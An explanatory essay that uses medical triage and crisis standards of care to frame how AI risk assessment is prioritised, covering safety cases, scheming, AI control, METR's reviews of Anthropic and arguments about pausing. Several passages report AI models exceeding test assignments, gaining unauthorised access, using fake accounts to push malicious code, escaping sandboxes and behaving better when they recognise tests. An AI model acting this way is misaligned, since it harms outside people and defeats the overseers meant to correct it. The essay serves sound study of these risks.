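# Prioritizing AI Risk Assessment When Full Safety Assurance Is Out of Reach

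## What are triage and crisis standards of care?

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. AI developers and outside evaluators use tests, audits, analysis and expert judgment to assess threats, which are specific ways a system could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, there are many threats to assess, and skilled evaluators, computing power and time are in short supply. Nobody can currently examine every serious threat well enough to show that such a model is safe, so someone has to decide which threats to examine first and which to leave unexamined.

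Doctors have faced decisions like this since at least the Napoleonic Wars. Triage means sorting patients by priority when not all can be treated in time. Governments and hospitals also draw up crisis standards of care in advance, for disasters so large that hospitals cannot maintain their usual standard of care. Both ideas have a settled vocabulary and a record of use, so they are useful to anyone who has to allocate scarce AI safety effort.

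### Where triage came from

The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and people first used it for sorting farm produce. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) sets three conditions for medical triage: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient individually, and that worker follows an established plan. Triage is pointless if there are no resources at all. By this definition, a legislature that divides a health budget among regions is not doing triage, because it doesn't assess individual patients. A surgeon who picks patients on a hunch isn't doing triage either, because the choice doesn't follow an established plan.

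Military surgeons wrote the first triage rules. Most scholars credit Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, with the earliest. He wrote of the Russian campaign of 1812 that the dangerously wounded should be treated first, whatever their rank. Larrey considered only urgency. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson added the prospect of success, arguing that surgeons should put off treating the lightly wounded and those who would probably die with or without an operation. Nikolai Pirogov, a Russian surgeon in the Crimean War, sorted casualties into four groups that look quite modern. *The Life and Work of Nikolai Ivanovich Pirogov (1810-1881)* lists them as the hopeless, whom Pirogov left to the priest and the nurses; those who needed surgery urgently; those whose surgery could wait a day or two; and the walking wounded.

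During the First World War, triage began to account for the time each patient's treatment required. Iserson and Moskop quote a surgical manual of the period on a hospital of 300 or 400 beds that suddenly receives a thousand or more cases. According to the manual, one urgent patient who needs a long operation may have to wait, because surgeons could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the same hours. This goes further than Wilson did, because the patient who waits is someone the surgeons could have saved.

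Military history also shows that triage depends on a choice of goal. When the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds, because those with gonorrhea could return to duty. This use of a scarce drug made sense for maintaining fighting strength but not for treating the sickest. Civilian hospitals adopted triage later, and the first systematic description of its use in their emergency departments dates from 1964.

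### START, step by step

The most widely used triage method for mass-casualty incidents in the United States is START (simple triage and rapid treatment). According to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, staff at Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills.

1. The rescuer asks everyone who can walk to move to a marked area. Those who do so get a green tag.
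2. The rescuer goes to each person who has stayed behind and checks for breathing. If there is none, the rescuer tries to open the airway. A person who still does not breathe gets a black tag.
3. If the person is breathing, the rescuer counts the breaths. More than 30 a minute means a red tag.
4. The rescuer checks the circulation. A red tag goes to anyone with no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes more than two seconds to regain its color after pressure.
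5. The rescuer gives a simple command. A person who cannot follow it gets a red tag.
6. Everyone else gets a yellow tag.

The tags stand for four categories, described in *START Adult Triage Algorithm* on CHEMM, a US health department website. Green is *minor*, for slight injuries that are unlikely to get worse over days. Yellow is *delayed*, for injuries that may be life-threatening but should stay stable for several hours. Red is *immediate*, for people whom prompt treatment can help and who need it within minutes, or an hour at most. Black is *expectant*, for people who are unlikely to survive given their injuries, the level of care available, or both. They should still get pain relief and comfort.

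The words "or both" in that last definition are important because they make "expectant" a description of the patient and the situation together. A patient with a severe burn might get a red tag near a city with an empty burn unit, but a black tag in a valley cut off by an earthquake. The World Medical Association's definition, which Iserson and Moskop reproduce, is more explicit, because it includes complex surgical cases that would force a physician to choose between them and other patients.

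START is cruder than this. It gives a quick first ordering of victims by medical condition, and the rescuer does not count ambulances or beds. A person who does not breathe gets the same black tag whether there are five victims or five hundred. Someone else then has to use that ordering to decide who gets ambulances and operating rooms. StatPearls notes that primary triage systems of this kind do not determine who gets which resource, and that some critics want methods that take supply into account.

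### Undertriage and overtriage

Sorting patients quickly can lead to errors. Undertriage means ranking a patient as less urgent than the patient really is, and overtriage means the opposite. An undertriaged patient may die while waiting. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* points out that giving immediate care to people who are not critically injured quickly depletes resources and can delay treatment for others. When resources are short enough, each patient wrongly tagged red delays care for a patient who was correctly tagged red.

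Rescuers using START make both errors fairly often. *METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, found that rescuers sorted 73% of victims correctly, overtriaged 14% and undertriaged 10%. It concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster tool. The average deserves some caution because accuracy in the individual studies ranged from 27% to 99% and most of them were not randomized. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, a separate analysis of 1,090 simulated casualties, found that 83.6% were sorted correctly, 12.6% were overtriaged and 3.7% were undertriaged. Those casualties came from planned exercises, though, and a real disaster is likely to be less orderly. In both analyses rescuers overtriaged more often than they undertriaged, which is probably the error most people would prefer if they considered each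 victim alone.

### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

START helps a rescuer decide whom to move first. A hospital running out of beds, masks or ventilators must also decide how far to depart from the care it normally gives. In 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, for guidance on this. The resulting report, *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009), describes three levels through which a hospital moves as demand outgrows supply.

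At *conventional* capacity, the space, staff and supplies match daily practice. At *contingency* capacity, they do not, but care remains functionally equivalent to usual care. At *crisis* capacity, care falls below usual standards, and the aim is to provide the best care possible in the circumstances. The level depends on the institution as well as the event, so the same disaster may leave a major trauma center at conventional capacity and push a small rural hospital into crisis.

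The N95 respirator, a tight-fitting mask that filters the air, is a simple example. *Strategies for Conserving the Supply of N95® Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, describes what staff should do with disposable N95s at each level.

- At conventional capacity, a nurse throws the mask away after each patient.
- At contingency capacity, the nurse may keep the same mask on while seeing several patients, and throws it away on taking it off.
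- At crisis capacity, the nurse may take the mask off and put it on again later, up to about five wearings in all if the maker gives no other limit.

Reusing a respirator is riskier than wearing a fresh one because the fit loosens and the surface may carry germs. If reuse still leaves too few, the hospital reserves respirators for the staff with the highest exposure, such as those in the room during procedures that spray infectious droplets, and others may get medical masks instead. The hospital chooses between people only at this last step, after trying to stretch the supply to cover everyone.

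In May 2021, after supplies had recovered from the COVID-19 shortage, CDC's *Summary for Healthcare Facilities* told hospitals not to use crisis strategies and to promptly resume conventional practice.

### The definition of crisis standards

The Institute of Medicine (2009) defined crisis standards of care as a major change in how health services normally work and in the care they can offer patients. They apply when a pervasive disaster, such as pandemic influenza, or a catastrophic one, such as an earthquake, makes this change necessary. Specific circumstances must justify the change, and a state government must formally declare it, recognizing that crisis operations will last for a sustained period. The declaration provides legal powers and protections for the staff who allocate scarce resources. A hospital does not need a declaration if it puts stable patients on cots for a few hours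 after a bombing and then returns to normal.

The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012) repeats the definition and puts more stress on whose needs count. According to the report, disasters justify temporary changes in practice and a shift of emphasis from the needs of individuals toward those of the community. The 2009 committee had insisted that ethical standards stay the same in a disaster even though the situation changes. These positions are compatible if doctors still owe the best care they can reasonably give, but owe it to everyone the disaster has affected as well as to their own patients. The definition does not settle the separate dispute over which allocation rule follows from that.

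Both reports treat crisis care as a last resort. Before formal triage of life-saving resources begins, the hospital must have used all its surge capacity and tried to conserve, substitute, adapt and reuse what it has. Regional, state and federal help must be insufficient, and transfers or deliveries must be impossible or too late. An emergency declaration must be in place or on the way. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't justify rationing, and a hospital short of ventilators must ask neighboring hospitals for them first.

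### First allocation and reallocation

According to the Institute of Medicine, triage can happen at three points in a patient's care. *Primary* triage takes place at first contact, through a dispatcher, an ambulance crew or an emergency department. *Secondary* triage is a reassessment after initial treatment. *Tertiary* triage comes later, often during a hospital stay, when staff judge how the patient has responded to further care. The *Utstein-Style Template for Uniform Data Reporting of Acute Medical Response in Disasters* describes triage as a continuous process that lasts as long as needs exceed resources and becomes more thorough as the mismatch shrinks.

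Reassessment can help a patient. If someone whom a triage officer has marked as expectant does better than predicted, or if more supplies arrive, that patient's category should change. But reassessment can also lead to reallocation, in which staff take a resource away from a person who already has it. Among the Institute of Medicine's sample strategies, a hospital at contingency capacity uses anesthesia machines as extra ventilators. At crisis capacity, staff may pump air by hand with a bag, and may move ventilators to the patients with the best chance of a good outcome. That can mean removing life support from one patient to give it to another who is more likely to survive. The committee called this the least practiced and least well-defined kind of triage, and perhaps the most ethically challenging.

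Deciding who gets the last free ventilator may involve the same survival forecast as deciding whether to take one from a patient who is using it, but most people feel that these are different acts. If a protocol covers only the first decision, staff have to improvise the second, and the committee thought such improvisation extremely risky.

### How triage differs from ordinary prioritizing

In many settings, triage means little more than setting priorities when there is too much to do. A busy emergency department treats a heart attack before a sprained ankle, but it eventually treats both. Iserson and Moskop count this as triage, but they point out that in a disaster, demand exceeds what the local system can supply, so triage can determine who gets treated at all.

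Under crisis standards, some people whom doctors would normally help get no curative treatment. The Institute of Medicine says that some patients who might be cured in normal times will die. Under its sample measures for ambulance services, crews in a crisis may not attempt resuscitation on cardiac arrest calls, and may decline to serve critically ill patients with little or no chance of survival. Moskop and Iserson (2007) explain in *Triage in Medicine, Part II* that a system that aims at the greatest overall benefit may direct physicians to deny care to a severely injured patient whom they could save, so that the same resources can save several others.

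Such a system needs a stronger justification than a to-do list does. It also requires planners to say openly which cases will not be dealt with. In ordinary prioritizing, they can avoid this by saying that every case will be dealt with eventually.

### From patients to threats

The table below applies the medical terms to AI assessment by analogy. The right-hand column gives proposed meanings, not established usage among AI evaluators.

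| Medical term | Counterpart in AI assessment |
|---|---|
| Patient | A threat, together with the people it endangers |
| Ventilator | Evaluator time, computing power and access to the model |
| Survival | Harm averted |
| Expectant | A threat that evaluators set aside because the effort at hand is unlikely to reduce the harm |
| Undertriage | Ranking a serious threat too low, so that it gets too little assessment |
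| Overtriage | Ranking a minor threat too high, so that it uses up effort |
| Reallocation | Moving evaluators off a threat they are already studying |
| Crisis standards of care | Rules, planned in advance, for the assessment that is still possible when the usual standard is not |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. A ventilator keeps a patient alive, but an assessment averts harm only if somebody acts on its findings. A rescuer can see who is breathing before deciding whom to treat, whereas evaluators often cannot tell how serious a threat is until they have done much of the work they were trying to ration. An expectant patient who gets no treatment usually dies, which is terrible but ends the need for resources, while a threat that evaluators set aside remains and may grow.

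Unlike medicine, which has the Institute of Medicine's reports, AI assessment has no generally accepted full crisis standard that includes conditions for declaring it, an order of priority and a way back to normal practice. It is unclear whether anyone has published a complete draft of one.

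## Why can the safety of frontier AI not be fully assured now?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A high-assurance safety case is strong enough, and open enough to audit, to show that the chance of catastrophe is very low. Many safety researchers would like AI developers to produce high-assurance cases, but nobody appears to have done so for a frontier model. Developers therefore differ from hospitals under crisis standards of care, which fall back from a level of care they normally reach.

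In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies would probably fail to produce high-assurance safety cases for the systems that most need them, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He put a company's chance of producing one at under 20% if it builds and uses this kind of AI within four years, by about the start of 2029.

### What the case would have to show

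Greenblatt's limit is a total existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future, of less than 0.25% over the lifetime of the company. The total includes indirect routes, such as a model that sabotages safety research or a thief who runs a stolen copy. The number is a judgment about what most people would accept, weighed against deaths that powerful AI might help prevent. In developed countries, about 0.2% of people under 50 die each year. Greenblatt has some sympathy for a looser limit of 1%. Ideally the limit would apply to the whole industry, since ten companies that each ran a risk of 0.25% could together impose about 2.5%.

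To stay under 0.25%, a company would very likely have to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the best state hackers. The theft of a model might raise the risk of existential catastrophe considerably, though it would not be one in itself. Greenblatt thinks the case would need SL5, the highest security level on a scale defined by the think tank RAND, at which weights stay safe even from the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company can reach SL5 within four years, at least without crippling its productivity. Weaker security would be enough only if attackers found it cheaper and faster to train their own model than to steal one.

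The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's and behaves well to avoid correction. Good behavior is weak evidence because a schemer would show it too. Greenblatt considers scheming reasonably likely to begin with, and he doubts that known methods could show whether a model is scheming, even with a great deal of effort. Even if there is an 80% chance that a model is fine, the company may be unable to verify that it is, as a safety case requires. The company also has to set out its argument so that an auditor can check it, which is harder than convincing one expert who has spent a long time with the evidence.

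Earlier AI systems might do much of this work. Greenblatt optimistically guesses that the company would have one year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten, with delays and other difficulties halving the benefit. That would add about six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from the faster systems, and the company would first need good evidence that those systems were not sabotaging the research.

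### From 3% to 0.25%

Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance that all the observable evidence will look favorable: the model's architecture, its behavior, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Even then, he says, he might see a 3% chance that the model is scheming.

A 3% chance is odds of about 1 to 32, and 0.25% is odds of about 1 to 399. Moving from one to the other takes evidence that is a little over 12 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Greenblatt calls it 13 to 1. The company could look for further evidence that the model is not scheming. Or it could rely on AI control, which means monitoring and restrictions that would prevent serious damage even if the model were trying to cause it. In that case the sum is a multiplication:

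risk = chance of scheming × chance that scheming leads to catastrophe

If the first term is 3%, the second can be at most one in twelve. The table gives this limit for other starting points and targets.

| Chance of scheming | Limit for a 0.25% target | Limit for a 1% target | Limit for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| 3% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 3 | Target already met |
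| 0.75% | 1 in 3 | Target already met | Target already met |

These limits are generous because they let scheming account for all of the allowed risk, leaving none for theft or for insiders who misuse the model to seize power. Greenblatt thinks a 5% target would probably still require SL5 security.

Greenblatt guesses there is perhaps a 40% chance that control can't reduce the risk tenfold at a cost a competitive company could bear. If that guess is independent of the 15% chance of favorable evidence, the chance of getting both the evidence and the tenfold reduction is 15% times 60%, or 9%. The remaining risk would then be 0.3%, still slightly over the target. The 9% is not an estimate of overall success, since a company might succeed in other ways, such as through a breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings, but it shows why Greenblatt's estimate stays below 20%.

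All these figures are informed guesses, and the starting chance of scheming matters most. Someone whose estimate of that chance was a quarter as high would begin the last step at 0.75% and need only a threefold reduction. Someone who thinks scheming very improbable could accept the rest of the argument and still expect the case to succeed, at least on this point.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

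Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since published several reports arguing that particular risks from its models are low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the reports. The reviews partly test Greenblatt's argument, but the test was easy for the company because the models were weaker than the AI he had in mind.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assesses Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It argued generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks of more than tens of minutes, could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous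 goals. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of key assumptions, and interviewed staff. It found the evidence rigorous enough overall and agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model might act on bad aims "instinctually", without spelling them out in the written reasoning that evaluators read. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Anthropic's report did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so it was only part of a full safety case.

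METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed a similar argument about a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The verdict on the risk was again favorable ("very low but not negligible"), but METR considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that the model had recognized some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it knew of minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

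The May 2026 review concerned a different threat, that AI could automate research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also noted that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, which Anthropic had overlooked. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a nonpublic supplement from Anthropic, which included some results of internal monitoring for faster AI research.

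The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

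METR added a fifth review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could accept the conclusions while faulting the safety cases because it had other reasons to believe the conclusions. One was the record after release, but a company that needs a safety case before release does not have that record yet. A few weeks without incident are also too little evidence to tell a 0.25% risk of catastrophe from a 2% risk. Limited capability is a better reason for confidence, but that reason weakens with each new model.

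The wording of Anthropic's August case also suggests how far it is from Greenblatt's target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" meant 3% and "somewhat likely" meant 60% (illustrative numbers, not Anthropic's), the remaining risk could be as high as 1.2%, almost five times the target.

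METR judged the evidence more harshly as the models became stronger, which is what one would expect if Greenblatt's argument is right. The trend is only suggestive, because the reviews covered different threats and METR had different access each time. The reviews also provide little evidence about whether Anthropic could stop a determined government from obtaining its model weights.

### Why the evidence falls short

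**Time before release.** METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its pre-release check. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. After an earlier check of Mythos 5, METR (2026) wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. A company can provide more time by delaying release.

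One reason is a shortage of experienced evaluators. METR's autumn 2026 study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). More money would help, but evaluators need time to gain experience. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to know how evaluations can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. This probably excludes many of the people with the most relevant experience.

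More effort does fix some gaps. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious. Fixing this gap mostly took computing power, but the result is only reliable if Claude can be trusted to recognize misconduct by Claude models.

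The safety of frontier AI cannot be fully assured now partly because outside evaluators depend on companies for access to evidence. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. That month Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. But better access for evaluators does not always mean better evidence for everyone else. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The main obstacle is getting companies to share, whether by choice or because a government makes them, rather than a lack of money or time.

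**Some tests are too easy.** Evaluators can show that a model lacks an ability only if they have a task that it fails. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Evaluators can pay for harder tasks, but those may not stay hard for long. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times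 or as high as 3 times.

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that, in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

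More tests of the same kind would not settle such a dispute. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, and a scheming model that recognizes the test passes 90% of the time. A pass then favors safety by only 1.1 to 1. It would take 27 independent passes to reach Greenblatt's 13 to 1. But passes on similar tests would not be independent, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the others.

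Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning as well as watch its behavior, but this evidence can also become unreliable. If developers reward or penalize a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write what they want to see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists topics from the August report, including that Anthropic exposed this reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A developer can avoid this mistake in later training runs by accepting some drawbacks, but cannot easily undo it in a finished model.

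**Missing science.** Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce much more capable systems. More money and time can help research on these problems, but they don't guarantee an answer by a given date. This is probably the most serious of the gaps, since even a large, well-paid team with full access would not know which measurements would justify a claim of 0.25%.

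### What partial assurance can do

Outside review has improved Anthropic's work without proving its models safe. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The fourth cybersecurity incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing material for an outside evaluator.

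Greenblatt thinks that when a company would go ahead even without a safety case, risk analysis is often the better approach. This means estimating how large the risks are and what would reduce them, without requiring a passing result. He would judge a test by what happens if the result is bad, and considers it worthwhile if it could produce clear evidence of danger that people outside the company can follow, or if it helps developers choose between safety techniques. He is less enthusiastic about a test that could support a safety case if it went well but would change nobody's actions if it went badly.

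Cotra reaches a similar view from the evaluator's perspective. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could check the quality of the evaluators' work.

A pass-or-fail safety case has an advantage over risk analysis because it can define in advance when a company should stop. A risk estimate of 2% or 5% does not oblige anyone to act. But a safety case obliges a company to stop only if the company has committed to doing so. A critic whose list appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as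 necessary for flexibility.

A company that fails to make a safety case learns that at least one threat is not under control, but not necessarily which threat to work on first. Risk analysis also helps with this choice, because even rough estimates of likelihood and harm let evaluators compare threats.

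## Is the shortage of safety effort forced or chosen?

An AI developer decides when to train and release a model, and each new model brings threats that somebody has to assess. If the developer waited, the same evaluators could examine more of them. A developer that skips threats because time is short is therefore partly responsible for the shortage. Doctors wrote triage rules for disasters such as earthquakes, which hospitals do not cause, so it is fair to ask whether a developer can use those rules to defend itself.

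### The objection step by step

The objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Scarcity excuses someone for leaving a serious threat unexamined only if that person could not have avoided the scarcity at a reasonable cost.
2. Safety effort on a frontier model is scarce largely because the developer sets the schedule for training and release.
3. If the developer delayed, evaluators and safety staff could examine threats that they would otherwise skip.
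4. The cost of delay is reasonable, given the harm at stake.
5. Therefore scarcity does not excuse the developer, which must either delay or show that one of these premises is false.

Hospitals already follow something like the first premise, since they may begin formal triage only after stretching their supplies and asking neighboring hospitals for help. They do choose some of their shortages, because managers decide how many spare ventilators to buy. But buying too few ventilators does not increase the number of patients, whereas training a stronger model adds threats.

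When a developer has caused its own shortage of safety effort, the developer cannot use the shortage as an excuse, but someone still has to rank the threats. Suppose a hospital's managers sell half the ventilators just before flu season. The doctors should still give the remaining ones to the patients who will benefit most, but the managers cannot cite the triage protocol to defend the deaths.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, accepts much of the second premise. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it. He also accepts a version of the third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn more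 from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Greenblatt's pessimism about safety cases also depends on the schedule, since it assumes that the most powerful AI arrives within four years. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, the downsides of delay.

### The case that one company cannot wait

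Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped write the 2026 version of its safety policy, has defended the company's decision to drop its implied promise to pause alone if necessary. He expects that if Anthropic stopped by itself and tried to raise the alarm, it would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose ending it, and that a developer that stopped would give up that position without preventing the dangerous models from being built.

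Others, including Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by the leader as an opportunity rather than a warning. He seems to mean that they would not want a joint slowdown even if offered one.

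The same problem arises between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

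Karnofsky concedes that he sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers by the time its models may require it, except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Greenblatt's doubts about security are much the same. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic should not make such a sacrifice alone, but neither he nor Greenblatt says that the security would be impossible even with it.

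His competition argument holds only if a careful company that stays in the race lowers the risk from its rivals by more than its own models add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if the company dropped out. If it stays in front, rivals copy its safety methods and governments take its advice, so the risk from rivals falls to 8%, while its own models add 1%. The total is about 9%, so staying in the race was safer. But if its influence lowers the risk from rivals only to 9.5%, the total is a little over 10%, and the company has made things worse by staying.

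### What the competition argument leaves out

Nobody seems to have published that comparison. For *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, looked for one and reviewed the public safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They knew of no analysis in which Anthropic had estimated the risk it causes and weighed it against the risk it prevents. They suspect that an honest calculation would show an unacceptable risk, and that companies avoid making one because it would discourage investors and alarm policymakers.

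More broadly, they object that the frameworks list the dangers a company has thought of and treat everything else as acceptable. None of the five stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, or described a process for assigning probabilities to the total risk. Several treated test scores as the upper limit of a model's abilities, though a model may be able to do more than a test shows. Engineers in mature industries assume they have missed something important and allow for it.

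This criticism also bears on triage. A hospital that declares a crisis admits that some patients will go without care. A developer cannot claim that it had to leave serious threats unexamined while publishing a framework that implies those threats are small. Low risk would not be an emergency, and if the risk may be high, the developer has to explain why it is going ahead. Collman and colleagues reviewed documents from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports that describe likelihoods in words, so the criticism is partly out of date. But a phrase such as "very unlikely" is still hard to use in a comparison like the one above.

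Collman and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic had removed from its framework a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Pausing is more expensive for a company that hasn't prepared for it. Some of the cost that later looks forced is therefore, like the missing ventilators, the result of an earlier choice.

A careful company that slowed down would also lose only some of its influence. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. He acknowledges that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that it could set an example from second place.

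When Karnofsky defended Anthropic's 2026 policy, critics also argued that a cautious developer stops being cautious if it keeps up with an incautious one by moving just as fast. They said he treated political will as a fact about the world, when the leading companies do a lot to create it, and that a company makes a pause less likely by telling the public that a pause is impossible. Some also objected that people who stand to become rich from Anthropic's shares were judging whether Anthropic could stop. Their financial interest is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong.

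Every company can argue that its rivals will continue. Each may believe that it is the careful one, but they can't all be right.

### Delays in 2026

Several companies delayed model training in 2026, so the claim that no company can wait needs some qualification. According to Axios, OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a locked test environment in the summer and hacked at least two outside companies. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

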